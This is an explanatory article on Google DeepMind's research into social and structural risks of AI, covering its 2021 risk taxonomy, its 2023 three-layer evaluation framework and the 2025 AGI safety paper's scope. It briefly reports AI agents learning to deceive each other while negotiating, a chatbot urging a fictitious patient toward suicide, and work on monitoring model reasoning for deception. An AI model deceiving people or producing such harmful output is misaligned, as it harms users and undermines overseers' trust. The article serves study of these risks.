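# Google DeepMind's research on the social effects of AI and its exclusion of structural risk from AGI safety

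## Background on structural risk and sociotechnical evaluation

Google DeepMind is Google's artificial intelligence (AI) research laboratory. Its researchers have published two papers on AI safety that seem at first to conflict. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues argued that testing an AI system on its own cannot establish whether it is safe, and that evaluators must also study the people who use it and its wider effects on society. Eighteen months later, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues set out the company's approach to preventing severe harm from much more capable systems. They named four areas of risk but excluded one of them, structural risk, which is roughly harm that arises from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems. The second paper therefore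 leaves out a large part of what the first said evaluators must study. How much the papers conflict depends largely on the meaning of a few terms, some of which predate both.

### AGI, evaluation and technical safety work

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no single agreed definition. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), the company blog post that introduced the 2025 paper, describes it as AI that is at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. In the paper itself, Shah and colleagues plan for a more capable system, "Exceptional AGI", which matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. They take this level from a scale that Morris and colleagues published in 2023. They thought it plausible that developers would build powerful systems of this kind by 2030. The 2023 framework for sociotechnical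 evaluation covers generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video. People were already using these systems in medicine, news and companionship when the framework was published.

Weidinger and colleagues define evaluation as the practice of measuring an AI system's performance or impact. It can be exploratory, as when researchers watch how people try to use a system. It can also follow fixed steps, in which the evaluator picks a target such as a risk of harm, turns it into something observable, measures it, and judges the result against a standard such as "fair" or "safe enough". Both choosing what to measure and judging the result involve value judgements.

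Mitigation makes the harm less likely or less serious. For hacking, a developer can evaluate a model by testing it on tasks that stand in for the work of a cyberattack. A high score shows that the model might help an attacker, but to prevent that, the developer has to train the model to refuse harmful requests, restrict it to vetted users, or monitor how people use it. In the approach to misuse that Shah and colleagues describe, the developer evaluates the model first and adds safeguards if it finds the dangerous capability.

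An organisation that can measure a risk often cannot reduce it. An AI company could pay for a careful study of workers who lost their jobs to its product, but it would have no power to change unemployment insurance. An organisation may also be able to reduce a risk before it can measure it. Shah and colleagues want mitigations ready before anyone has clear evidence of the capabilities behind a severe harm, because such a harm is too serious to wait for and observe first.

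In this literature, "technical" safety work means work on the AI system and the controls around it, including training the model, limiting its access, monitoring it, and protecting its weights (the learned numbers that define the model) from theft. Governance means standards, laws, institutions and agreements between companies. Shah and colleagues call technical work "only half of the picture" and say that without governance, competition could push companies into a race to the bottom on safety. The distinction is not sharp, since their list of measures against misuse includes using AI to quickly patch vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure, a technical measure that acts on society's defences rather than on the model.

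### Leveson's systems view of accidents

A sociotechnical system needs both people and machines to work as intended. Weidinger and colleagues apply the term to AI and take much of the reasoning behind it from system safety, a branch of engineering that American aerospace engineers started in the 1950s to cope with increasingly complex military aircraft and ballistic missiles. They rely most on the work of Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

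Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, argues that accidents can happen even when no component fails, contrary to a common assumption. A component fails when it does not perform its intended function, which engineers specify in advance as a set of requirements. Reliability is the probability that something meets its requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, which are events that cause an unplanned and unacceptable loss. A component can therefore meet every requirement and still contribute to an accident if the requirements do not fit together.

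Her example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA launched in January 1999 and lost during its descent to Mars. Nobody knows the cause for certain, but the most likely explanation involves the sensors on the lander's three legs, which were meant to detect contact with the ground. As the legs unfolded during the descent, the sensors produced spurious signals, which was normal and which engineers expected. The onboard software interpreted the signals as a landing, because its programmers had been told that was what such signals would mean. It shut down the descent engines too early, and the spacecraft fell to the surface.

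On this account, the legs and the software both met their specifications, but the designers had not allowed for how the two would interact. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, as opposed to a component failure accident, in which a part breaks. More reliable parts would not have saved the lander, because a more dependable copy of the same program would have cut the engines at the same moment.

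Her theory counts people and organisations as components, along with hardware and code. Some operators have caused accidents by following the procedures they were trained in, while others have prevented accidents by ignoring procedures that were unsafe in the circumstances. In *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson therefore proposes accident models that treat the social and technical sides of a system as one integrated process. The safety assessment also depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. In another of Leveson's examples, a chemical plant may make its product very reliably while releasing toxins into the surrounding area. An engineer who looks only at output would miss the danger to the people living nearby.

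Weidinger and colleagues apply this argument to AI. They write that component-based safety methods were developed in industries that handled hazardous materials in constrained settings. Analysts worked out how each part or step could fail in isolation and treated the sum of these assessments as an evaluation of the whole. The method breaks down where software and people interact freely, as when millions of people use the same chatbot for different purposes. Testing the model alone can then miss failures that arise from its interaction with users, much as testing the lander's software without the legs can miss failures that arise from the interaction between them.

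The comparison is limited, though, because a single project had authority over both the lander's legs and its software, and could have fixed the problem once somebody had noticed it. Nobody has that kind of authority over society. Leveson does apply her methods beyond single machines, for instance to the safety of pharmaceuticals, but in such cases the power to change things is spread over companies, regulators and doctors. Her work gives a strong reason to study interactions, but less reason to think that the company whose product is one of the interacting parts can put them right.

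### Zwetsloot and Dafoe on accidents, misuse and structure

The term "structural risk" came to AI policy from political science. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) introduced the idea in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an essay for Lawfare, a website on law and national security. Remco Zwetsloot was then a doctoral student at Yale, and Allan Dafoe directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford. Dafoe later joined Google DeepMind and co-authored the AGI safety paper.

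At the time, most analysts sorted the risks of AI into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant people using AI unethically, for example to make fake video for a phishing attack. An accident meant an AI system behaving in a way nobody intended, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought this division useful but much too narrow, because both categories focus on the last step in the causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that went wrong. Policy then concentrates on the same step, with ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culprits. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that the chain is usually much longer and offers many more places to intervene.

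They illustrate this with the death of a pedestrian struck by an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. A better vision system would not have prevented the crash. More engineers, or more capable ones, might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressures. According to the essay, safety also required changing those pressures, which countries often do through regulation and legal liability that apply to every competitor.

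In the Uber case, existing incentives made an AI system more dangerous. Zwetsloot and Dafoe were equally interested in the reverse, where AI changes the situation in which people make decisions. Nuclear deterrence depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to track missiles and submarines, a state might doubt that its weapons would survive a first strike, and in a crisis it would feel pressure to escalate before its opponent did. War could follow even if no AI system malfunctioned and nobody misused one, and the fighting might not involve AI at all. They did not claim to know how plausible this scenario was. They also saw structural mechanisms behind less dramatic harms, including job losses, monopolies and the erosion of privacy.

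People who use the two older perspectives, misuse and accidents, look for an individual who could have cut the risk substantially by behaving differently. Those who take the structural perspective assume that in many situations the risk would stay about the same even if one individual behaved differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where asking how the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

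Their own Uber example does not clearly pass this test, because the car would probably have stopped if the engineers had left the brake on. The structural point is better put as a claim about future crashes, since other engineers under the same pressure would be likely to make similar trade-offs. "Structural" can therefore describe causes that are present to some degree in almost any accident, or it can name a separate class of risks. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later forum post that builds on the essay, allows for a class of risks in which structural causes are especially important, though with vague boundaries. Rohin Shah, later the first-named author of the AGI safety paper, wrote in a comment on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* that "structural" suggested to him a problem for which no specific person or organisation was in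 the wrong. This reading depends on blame, so it can classify a case differently from a test of what would have prevented the harm.

The ambiguity matters for decisions about scope because a way of looking at risk is harder for a research team to set aside than a class of risks, which it can leave to others. Zwetsloot and Dafoe meant their perspective to apply even to cases that first look like ordinary accidents or misuse. Either way, they looked beyond the individual laboratory for remedies. They argued that when a situation pushes everyone in it towards risky behaviour, the most effective policy is often to change people's behaviour in a coordinated way, through shared norms and institutions, and they wanted social scientists and historians to join engineers in this work.

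Structural risk and sociotechnical evaluation overlap only partly. A study of whether a chatbot leaves one person with a false belief is sociotechnical, but it may not involve any structural risk. The nuclear scenario is entirely structural, and an evaluator would never discover it by watching people use an AI product.

### DeepMind and Google DeepMind

DeepMind launched in 2010, and Google acquired it in 2014, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google merges its DeepMind and Google Brain AI research groups* (2023). On 20 April 2023, Google DeepMind (2023) announced that it had been formed from DeepMind and the Brain team from Google Research, with DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, in charge. Hassabis told staff that the merger would speed up progress towards more capable AI, built safely and responsibly. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and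 Brain research*, described the merger as Google's latest attempt to avoid falling behind in the AI race. The 2023 framework appeared six months later, so both documents at issue come from the merged company.

DeepMind had employed both ethics and technical safety researchers well before that. Legassick and Harding (2017), in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, introduced a new research unit and stated that "technology is not value neutral". Two months later, DeepMind (2017) mentioned this unit alongside an established technical safety team responsible for keeping future systems dependable and under meaningful human control. The wider field was similarly divided. The Next Web's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind*, which summarises a Guardian profile of the philosopher Iason Gabriel, describes one camp that worried about a future superintelligence going rogue and another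 that worked on present harms such as biased facial recognition. Gabriel joined DeepMind in 2017 and co-wrote the 2023 framework; MINT Research's *Iason Gabriel* places him in the company's Ethics Research Team. The 2025 paper's first author works in the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe as the company's main group working directly on technical approaches to existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future.

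More recently, the company has begun publishing work on both subjects in one place. In September 2026, Curi (2026) reported in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* on the launch of the DeepMind Institute, a forum for researchers from inside and outside Google. In one of the first essays on the institute's website, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argue for keeping the reasoning of AI systems readable so that people can monitor it for deception. In another, Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas assess eleven policies that societies could use to manage economic disruption from AI.

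## The 2021 list of 21 risks from language models

In December 2021, sixteen months before DeepMind merged with Google Brain, its researchers published *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021). The paper lists 21 risks from language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Most chatbots and voice assistants did not yet use such models, so the researchers had to reason partly from older technologies.

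### How DeepMind compiled the list

The 23 authors began work in autumn 2020 and finished in summer 2021. They gathered possible risks from research on AI ethics, AI safety, linguistics, race and gender, from news reports and civil society organisations, and from their own experience. *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), a shorter version for an academic conference, describes the method in more detail. The researchers held workshops inside DeepMind to look for risks, including ones that had not yet appeared, and then searched the literature for any they had missed. They did not estimate how likely or how serious each risk was.

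The 2021 report labels eleven of the risks "observed" and ten "anticipated". An observed risk was a well-documented problem that needed a mitigation strategy. An anticipated risk needed further analysis to establish how likely it was and in what circumstances it would matter. Observed risks had not always been seen in a language model. For example, the report gives this label to the risk that digital assistants reinforce stereotypes of women as submissive, but its evidence came mainly from commercial voice assistants.

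The paper deliberately excludes the working conditions of people who label training data, hardware supply chains, and models that combine language with vision or robotics. It also excludes risks that depend on capabilities several years away or on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. For these, it refers readers to the literature on existential risk and AI safety. The 2022 version does the same, but notes that many current risks intersect with longer-term concerns.

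The researchers who studied social harms therefore also limited their scope, but by time and capability, whereas Shah and colleagues later excluded a type of cause. Some topics fell on both sides of this limit. For example, when Weidinger and colleagues discussed how chatbots might manipulate users, they cited a 2017 experiment in which AI agents learnt to deceive each other while negotiating, without being designed to.

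### The six areas

The list sorts the risks into six areas, mostly by how the harm comes about. Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity arise because a model reproduces the patterns in its training text, including the unjust ones. When Abid and colleagues tested GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, it likened "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23% of cases. Information hazards come from true information that causes harm when disclosed. ScatterLab's chatbot Lee Luda, for example, disclosed names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data.

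Misinformation, by contrast, arises because training teaches a model which statements are likely, and a likely statement may be false. The harm can be serious in medicine. When medical practitioners tested a chatbot based on GPT-3, it told a fictitious patient to commit suicide. Malicious use covers harm that people cause deliberately, for instance by producing disinformation cheaply. A college student used GPT-3 to write a fake blog post that reached first place on the website Hacker News, and few readers noticed. Human-computer interaction covers harms that arise when people trust a conversational system too much. Ischen and colleagues found that people disclosed more private information to a human-like chatbot than to a machine-like one.

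In these five areas, the harm usually comes from something a model writes or a conversation someone has with it. The sixth area, "automation, access, and environmental harms", covers harms that arise when many people and businesses use language models and some groups gain much more than others. Weidinger and colleagues describe these harms as more abstract and indirect than the rest, but just as pressing. They are hard to forecast because their size depends on wider commercial, economic and social factors.

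### Environmental and economic harms

Large models run on electricity, which causes carbon emissions when it comes from fossil fuels, and their data centres need fresh water for cooling. Earlier research had concentrated on the energy used in training, but the authors expected everyday operation to use more in total. Amazon Web Services claimed that running models made up 90% of the demand for machine learning in the cloud, and Nvidia put the share at 80–90% of the total workload. These were the companies' own figures for machine learning in general, so they are only a rough guide to language models. More efficient training might not reduce total energy use, because developers could respond by training larger models, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox.

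Language models could affect jobs by automating tasks such as answering customers' questions, translating documents and writing code. The paper treats widespread unemployment as unlikely in the short to medium term. Based on the effects of industrial robots and early AI applications, it sees a greater risk that AI will create few highly paid jobs in research and development and many poorly paid ones, such as checking a model's output. Income inequality could then grow even if total employment held steady. Work could also get worse for people who kept their jobs. Robots had made some warehouse work safer, but some workers faced a faster pace, tighter control and less human contact, and customer service staff might face the same problems.

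The harm to creative economies depends on a possible gap in copyright law. A model might produce a story or melody that is different enough from the original to be legal but similar enough to replace it. Human imitators can do this too, but it takes them time and money. If models did it at scale, original work could become less profitable. The paper also notes that cheap substitutes could give more people access to educational and creative material.

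Unequal access begins with differences in internet connections, hardware, language and skill, and it can then reinforce itself. Developers find it easier to build products for groups whose language a model handles well, so other groups get fewer useful products and a smaller share of the economic gains.

A developer has more control over some of these harms than others. It affects energy use and access by choosing how large its model is and which languages to train it on. It has much less control over whether call-centre workers lose their jobs or spend their days checking a chatbot's answers, which depends on their employers, their bargaining rights and the demand for labour. Job losses are closer to what Shah and colleagues later called structural risk, because one company's restraint would probably do little if its competitors sold similar products.

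### Points of origin and mitigation

Weidinger and colleagues traced the risks back to what they called points of origin to work out where someone could intervene. They discussed six: the choice of training data, the model's robustness, its structure and training process, its computing costs, the uses people make of it, and the accessibility of products built on it. If a model leaks a phone number, for example, the leak originates in training data that contained the number. The developer can remove private details from the data, restrict access to the model, or use differential privacy, a mathematical framework that limits how much anyone can learn about one individual from a dataset. Weidinger and colleagues recommend combining such measures.

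They noted that fixing a risk further downstream is sometimes more practical than fixing it at its origin. Knowing the origin still helps, because two harms that look the same to the victim can need different fixes. For example, a model might reveal a person's address because it memorised the address, or correctly guess her religion from the way she writes. Removing her details from the training data would prevent the leak but not the guess, which relies on patterns in data about other people. To prevent the guess, the developer would have to stop the model from making that type of inference.

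This reasoning suits harms that start with the model or its data, but is less helpful for harms caused by the developer's circumstances. The six points of origin do not include competitive pressure, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe had emphasised in their account of the Uber crash.

The proposed mitigations include careful selection of training data, research on more robust models, better benchmarks, limited releases, product design, projects that involve affected communities, and regulation. Product designers can deal with some problems themselves, for instance by not presenting an assistant as a submissive woman. Misinformation also needs action from policymakers and civil society. Whoever acts has to consider several risks together, because methods for reducing toxic language have made models work less well for marginalised groups.

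Weidinger and colleagues believed that every risk on the list had a feasible path to mitigation. Their case is weak on jobs, for which the 2021 report offers no specific remedy. In the 2022 version, they suggest skills programmes, economic policy and monitoring of the socioeconomic effects of language models. Monitoring would only measure the harm, and economic policy is a matter for governments.

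### What the authors asked of developers

Weidinger and colleagues thought that successful mitigation required a clear allocation of responsibility, but they devoted only one paragraph to the responsibilities of organisations. They wrote that research organisations working on language models had a responsibility to address "many" of the risks, and gave several reasons. Research turned into products quickly, which left outsiders little time to anticipate problems. Few organisations had the skills and computing power to train or adapt these models, and only a few research groups and application developers had access to them in raw form. The organisation that trained a model often built products on it too. They concluded that the responsibilities "fall significantly upon" the developers.

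This is a real demand, but it is vague. The 2021 paper does not specify which risks "many" covers, what developers must do before releasing a model, or who should handle the remaining risks. Its reasons also apply better to bias or leaked data, which developers can find more easily with privileged access to a model, than to job losses. In 2022 the researchers added that developers may address some risks, such as discrimination that comes from training data, more effectively during early research and training than during product development.

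### How the labels have aged

"Taxonomy of Risks Posed by Language Models" (2022) expected more of the anticipated risks to be observed over time. It moved disinformation to the observed group, but much of the evidence was already in the 2021 report, including the student's blog post and research showing that people had trouble telling machine-written fake news from the human kind. Both suggest that a model can produce convincing disinformation, but neither documents a political campaign that used one. The 2022 paper also moved unequal access from observed to anticipated, although the argument for it barely changed. The labels therefore depend partly on how much evidence was required to call a risk observed.

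Both versions of the list classed fraud as an anticipated risk and gave the example of people passing off a model's text as their own in an exam. By 2025 Kovari had published an article on best practices for combating plagiarism involving ChatGPT, which suggests that educators were already dealing with such cheating, though it does not establish how common it was.

The "anticipated" label on the risk to jobs is harder to update. Weidinger and colleagues wrote that the specific impact of language models on the harms in the sixth area was hard to separate from other factors. A fall in call-centre employment, for instance, could come from language models, weak demand or a move to cheaper countries, so the risk might keep its label for some time after the harm had begun.

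### Use in the AI Risk Repository

Other researchers have since used the DeepMind list to organise risks from across the field. For *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks. They started from the 2022 version of the list because its categories were among the most comprehensive, it had been revised several times, and it and related papers were among the most cited in their review. They sorted risks into its six areas, looked for themes among those that did not fit, revised the categories and repeated the process, ending with seven domains and 24 subdomains. A single reviewer coded each risk, and the team has not formally tested whether independent users would sort risks the same way.

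The risks that most often did not fit concerned the safety and limitations of AI systems, attacks on their security, and competition between developers or other failures of governance. Part of this gap follows from the scope that DeepMind's researchers chose in 2021. They largely left AI systems that pursue their own goals in conflict with human ones to the AI safety literature, whereas the repository's new seventh domain includes them.

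The DeepMind list included several of the broad social effects that people associate with structural risk, but it had no category for competition as a cause of risk, and its stated exclusions do not explain the omission. Slattery and colleagues placed competition among the socioeconomic harms, beside inequality and environmental damage. They described developers or states racing for strategic or economic advantage, which makes them more likely to release unsafe systems.

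## The 2023 framework for evaluating capability, human interaction and systemic impact

In October 2023, Weidinger and colleagues, several of whom had compiled the 2021 list, proposed a way to measure risks of this kind. They divided safety evaluation into three layers according to what the evaluator studies. The capability layer covers the AI system and its technical parts. The human interaction layer covers people who use the system or come across its output, and the systemic impact layer covers society, the economy and the natural environment. Each layer adds context that evaluators need to judge whether a capability is likely to cause harm.

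A single risk can appear at all three levels. For dangerous information, for example, an evaluator can assess whether a model will produce harmful biological information, how likely someone is to make a dangerous compound by accident while using it as a laboratory assistant, and how a new biohazard made with its help might spread. Weidinger and colleagues thought the framework could help researchers who study social harms coordinate with those who study extreme risks.

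The layers have no order of importance, and evaluators do not have to finish one before starting another. An economist can study how an older technology affected jobs while engineers are still checking a new model's training data. The boundaries between layers are gradual. If a tester tries to make a model produce harmful content, the success rate measures a capability, but the effort the tester needed also measures human interaction. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position*, later matched the layers to three periods in the history of language technology, from early expert systems to chatbots. Weidinger and colleagues did not intend the layers as stages, though the match is a fair description of how researchers' interests widened.

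### Capability

Evaluators can test capabilities in several ways. Human annotators can judge a model's output against written criteria, such as whether an image is violent. Evaluators can score the model on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks. In adversarial testing, or red teaming, people or other AI systems try to provoke harmful output. Evaluators can also check the training data for private information, or measure the energy a model uses to produce an answer as an early sign of its environmental impact.

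Developers like benchmarks because they are cheap enough to run repeatedly during training and make it easy to compare models. However, a benchmark may not measure what it is supposed to. Blodgett and colleagues examined a test of harmful stereotyping based on associations between pairs of words. They found that some of the pairs were innocuous, such as "Norwegian" and "salmon", so a model could get a bad score partly for making harmless associations. Benchmarks also become less informative once developers train their models to do well on them, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

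The other methods have weaknesses too. Annotators' backgrounds affect their ratings, and some crowdworkers have used AI to do their annotation. Adversarial testers are limited by their imagination and skill, and people typically discover new ways to make a system fail after its public release.

Even a perfect capability test would only be a proxy for harm. It could show that a model often gives wrong answers about medicines, but not whether patients act on those answers or whether a pharmacist catches the mistakes.

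### Human interaction

Evaluations at this layer always need human participants. Some researchers have proposed simulating them with language models, but Weidinger and colleagues considered the method too immature to support decisions about real systems.

In behavioural experiments, researchers control the conditions to test causes, such as whether making a chatbot more human-like leads people to trust it too much. The findings may apply to many products, which is useful when nobody knows yet how people will use a model. However, the laboratory may be too artificial, and the participants are often white, educated and from rich countries. Small experiments can also miss small effects that would matter across millions of users.

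User research studies a particular product. Researchers might compare two versions of a feature, interview users, or ask them to talk aloud as they work. They can discover that people use the product in ways its designers did not intend, or that it works worse for some groups. The results often do not apply to other products. Companies have mostly used these methods to improve products rather than to assess risks, and they seldom publish what they find about risk. Weidinger and colleagues suggested that AI companies' existing user research teams could also evaluate safety.

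Researchers can also monitor how people use a system after release, which suits effects that develop slowly, such as emotional attachment to an AI companion. In one line of research, people played the board game Go with an AI teacher on an online platform, and the records showed lasting changes in their skill and style of play after the sessions. But monitoring alone rarely establishes cause. If lonely people talk to a chatbot for hours, the chatbot may have made them lonelier, or they may have sought it out because they were lonely. Weidinger and colleagues recommended following up with controlled experiments.

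### Systemic impact

Some effects become visible only when many people use an AI system. For example, if millions of writers rely on the same few models, their work may become more alike even though each is happy with the help. Weidinger and colleagues also included effects on a smaller scale, such as changes in how a hospital provides care.

In a staged release or pilot study, an organisation adopts a system under close observation. Researchers may spend time with the staff, as Marda and Narayan did with a police force, where they found that a non-generative AI system had amplified unfair discrimination. Pilots can also include experiments, which economists have used to measure how AI affects workers' productivity. But a local result may not hold elsewhere or at scale. For example, a firm that gives its staff a useful tool may gain an advantage that disappears once all its competitors have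 the tool too.

Impact assessments can be done before or after deployment. Those done afterwards can use economic statistics, surveys or interviews, but, as with the job losses on the 2021 list, it is hard to separate the effect of AI from other causes. Researchers can sometimes separate them with a natural experiment, such as a policy change that leads some places to adopt a technology sooner than others, but this works for only a limited range of questions. Weidinger and colleagues considered timing the more serious problem, because the evidence arrives too late to guide the system's development or prevent the harm.

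Forecasts and simulations are available earlier but are less certain. To forecast effects on jobs, researchers compare what AI systems can do, or may soon be able to do, with the tasks that make up each occupation. A large overlap means that AI could affect the occupation, but workers might either become more productive or lose their jobs. To predict which, forecasters also have to make assumptions about how employers will use the technology.

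The systemic layer groups effects by how far they reach, whatever caused them, whereas structural risk depends on how a harm comes about. For example, a government that used AI to flood an election with fake news could reduce public trust across a whole country, which would be a systemic impact even though the government acted deliberately. Like the 2021 list of harms, the 2023 list has no entry for competition between developers.

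### Misinformation at all three layers

In an appendix, Weidinger and colleagues worked through one harm, misinformation, in detail. They defined it as the often unintentional spread of false or misleading information and broke it into narrower concepts that evaluators could measure.

At the capability layer, evaluators can measure factual accuracy. The TruthfulQA benchmark, for instance, measures how often a model gives false answers learnt from human writing. Other tests compare a model's statements with Wikipedia or another reference source. These methods are less reliable for disputed political questions and for subjects where knowledge is still changing, as in the Covid-19 pandemic. They are also harder to apply to images and sound.

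Evaluators need to know how credible an output is as well as how accurate it is, because a falsehood that nobody believes may do no harm. The appendix's example is a video of a cat scuba diving. For images, evaluators can calculate the Fréchet inception distance, which compares generated pictures with real ones, but critics have found that it matches human judgements of quality poorly. Whether a person believes a picture also depends on what they already think and where they see it, which a test of the model alone cannot measure.

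At the human interaction layer, researchers test whether people can tell real material from synthetic material and whether false output changes their beliefs. Goldstein and colleagues, for example, measured the persuasiveness of AI-generated political propaganda in survey experiments. Researchers can test remedies such as labelling in the same way. There is evidence that labelling some content as fake makes people more inclined to believe content without a label. A company that counted only the fakes it had labelled would not notice that unlabelled fakes had become more convincing.

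At the systemic impact layer, evaluators can measure how much false synthetic content the public encounters. Allen and colleagues had estimated the prevalence of fake news in the United States from nationally representative samples of what people watched and read on phones, computers and television. Weidinger and colleagues suggested extending this method to AI-generated content. Evaluators could also track public trust in the media over time, as researchers have done for social media. To study effects on shared knowledge, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, between places with different levels of access to a generative AI system.

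Evaluating one layer is not enough. In May 2023, an AI-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon spread on Twitter, several news outlets reported it as real, and the US stock market briefly fell. An evaluator could have established beforehand that image generators could produce a convincing picture of an explosion. Predicting the false reports and the fall in the market would have required some knowledge of how journalists check pictures and how traders react to news.

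### The survey of existing evaluations

Weidinger and colleagues also counted the existing evaluations of each kind, collecting all those that they and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023. They included academic papers and online reports that applied an evaluation to a generative AI system. They left out methods that might work on generative AI but nobody had yet tried on it. The survey therefore understates what evaluators could have done with existing methods, especially at the two outer layers, where social scientists had studied older technologies for decades.

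*Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023), the company's blog post on the framework, reports that 85.6% of the evaluations concerned capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. Three quarters of the evaluations targeted text. Only four targeted audio and none targeted video, although developers already had systems that could produce convincing voices and music.

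Even the better-studied harms had thin coverage. The survey found 83 evaluations of representation harms, which include stereotyping and the poor depiction of certain groups. Of these, 60 covered only text, and 17% measured associations between binary gender and occupation, such as whether a model assumes that a nurse is a woman. Several benchmarks for discrimination covered only binary gender or skin colour, so evaluators could not use them to detect bias based on age, religion, disability or social class.

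This narrowness came partly from the reuse of existing tests. Researchers built Winogender and Winobias to study how language models work out whom a pronoun refers to. Others then adopted the two tests as general measures of bias, and evaluators of image models later copied the idea. As a result, evaluators commonly defined bias by a measure suited to a much narrower problem.

Weidinger and colleagues attributed some of the focus on capability to developers, who mostly published capability tests when they announced new models. A follow-up survey, *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), suggested two more reasons. AI practitioners know and prefer automated benchmarks, and outsiders can often send questions to a commercial model but cannot inspect its training data or filters.

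### Whether the gap has closed

The follow-up survey, by largely the same team, was more systematic. Rauh and colleagues searched academic databases, the websites of AI policy organisations and developers' technical documents, and invited submissions through a public form. They found more than 200 evaluations published between January 2018 and 15 December 2023. They searched only for publications in English and did not check the quality of the evaluations they included.

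The pattern was much the same. There were now 95 evaluations of representation and toxicity harms, and 23% of them measured associations between binary gender and occupation. Most evaluations still tested models in isolation, although studies of people and society were more common for some risks, including socioeconomic and environmental harms. There were still only four evaluations of audio and none of video.

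*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) drew on this survey to report that, by December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations accounted for interaction between people and AI, and fewer than 10% considered broader context. Compared with the first survey, the share covering human interaction appears to have fallen and the share covering broader context appears to have risen. This is weak evidence of a trend, because the surveys were only two months apart and used different search methods. In both, more than four in five evaluations were at the capability layer.

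Researchers from several universities and companies, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic, wrote the 2025 essay. They still saw "large gaps" and wanted more long-term studies of people who use personalised AI systems, as well as more monitoring after release. They saw some promise in Clio, Anthropic's tool for analysing how people use its models, and in WildBench, a benchmark built from real users' questions. Developers can use such data to improve their early tests. For example, if monitoring showed that a model wrote working code but that users often misunderstood it, the developer could start testing whether the code was easy to read.

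Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) similarly argued in *Reality Check* that evaluations focused on the technology itself were poorly suited to exploring the human and social factors that matter in schools, hospitals, banks and workplaces. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) cites reviews which found that most safety evaluations examined single responses to prompts written by researchers. Evaluations of longer conversations were scarce and mostly simulated attacks rather than everyday use. The paper also describes a small but growing body of research that uses logs of real conversations, for instance to study emotional reliance on AI.

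The gap had therefore not closed by 2025, though researchers had begun to work on it. None of these later papers repeated the count, so it is unclear how far the gap had narrowed.

Cost is part of the obstacle. In 2022, running HELM, a set of capability benchmarks from Stanford, once on 30 models took $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips for the open ones, even though Anthropic and Microsoft let the researchers use their models for free. Following thousands of users for a year would require a much larger budget, as well as access to the users.

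For this reason, Weidinger and colleagues argued in the 2025 essay that AI needed institutions like those that test medicines and cars. In their example of the Covid-19 vaccines, reports to a US database of adverse events helped researchers discover cases of heart inflammation, and the authorities then issued a warning and changed the recommended dosage for males aged 12 to 17. Their history of car safety shows how evaluators, by choosing what to measure, helped change who was expected to prevent harm. At first the industry concentrated on drivers' mistakes, and the remedies were driver education, licences and laws against drunk driving. When accidents continued to rise, attention turned to the design of the car, and manufacturers became responsible for its "crashworthiness". European rules later extended the idea to the safety of pedestrians and cyclists.

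### Who should evaluate what

The 2023 framework covers responsibility at more length than the 2021 report, but mainly in terms of who should do the evaluation. Weidinger and colleagues gave the leading role at each layer to those best placed to evaluate it because of their expertise, infrastructure or established practices, some of which the law requires.

AI developers are primarily responsible for evaluating the AI system itself, since they know the most about it and have the most freedom in how they build it. There are good reasons for independent auditors to test capabilities too, but developers must ensure that someone has evaluated their systems' capabilities for safety.

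Application developers, who turn a model into a product, are best placed to evaluate human interaction. They can find out whether the product works for different purposes and groups of users, and whether it has unintended effects. If they adapt the model or change its filters, they are also well placed to test those changes.

Weidinger and colleagues argued that governments, civic groups, organisations that represent technology users and other third parties are "often best positioned to perform evaluations of systemic impact". Third parties may have specialist knowledge of finance, public health or the environment, and some can use public data. Governments are responsible for public safety and are supposed to take a long view of it, which suits evaluations that last for years. In high-stakes fields, third parties may also be well placed to study how people interact with a product. But to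 test private systems before release, they may need new infrastructure and incentives, and standard methods that they and the developers agree on.

Other passages make it hard to read this division as excusing AI companies from studying their effects on society. Weidinger and colleagues described responsibility for comprehensive evaluation as shared, and wrote that all the actors usually have some responsibility at each layer. Weidinger and Isaac wrote that no layer is entirely the responsibility of a single actor.

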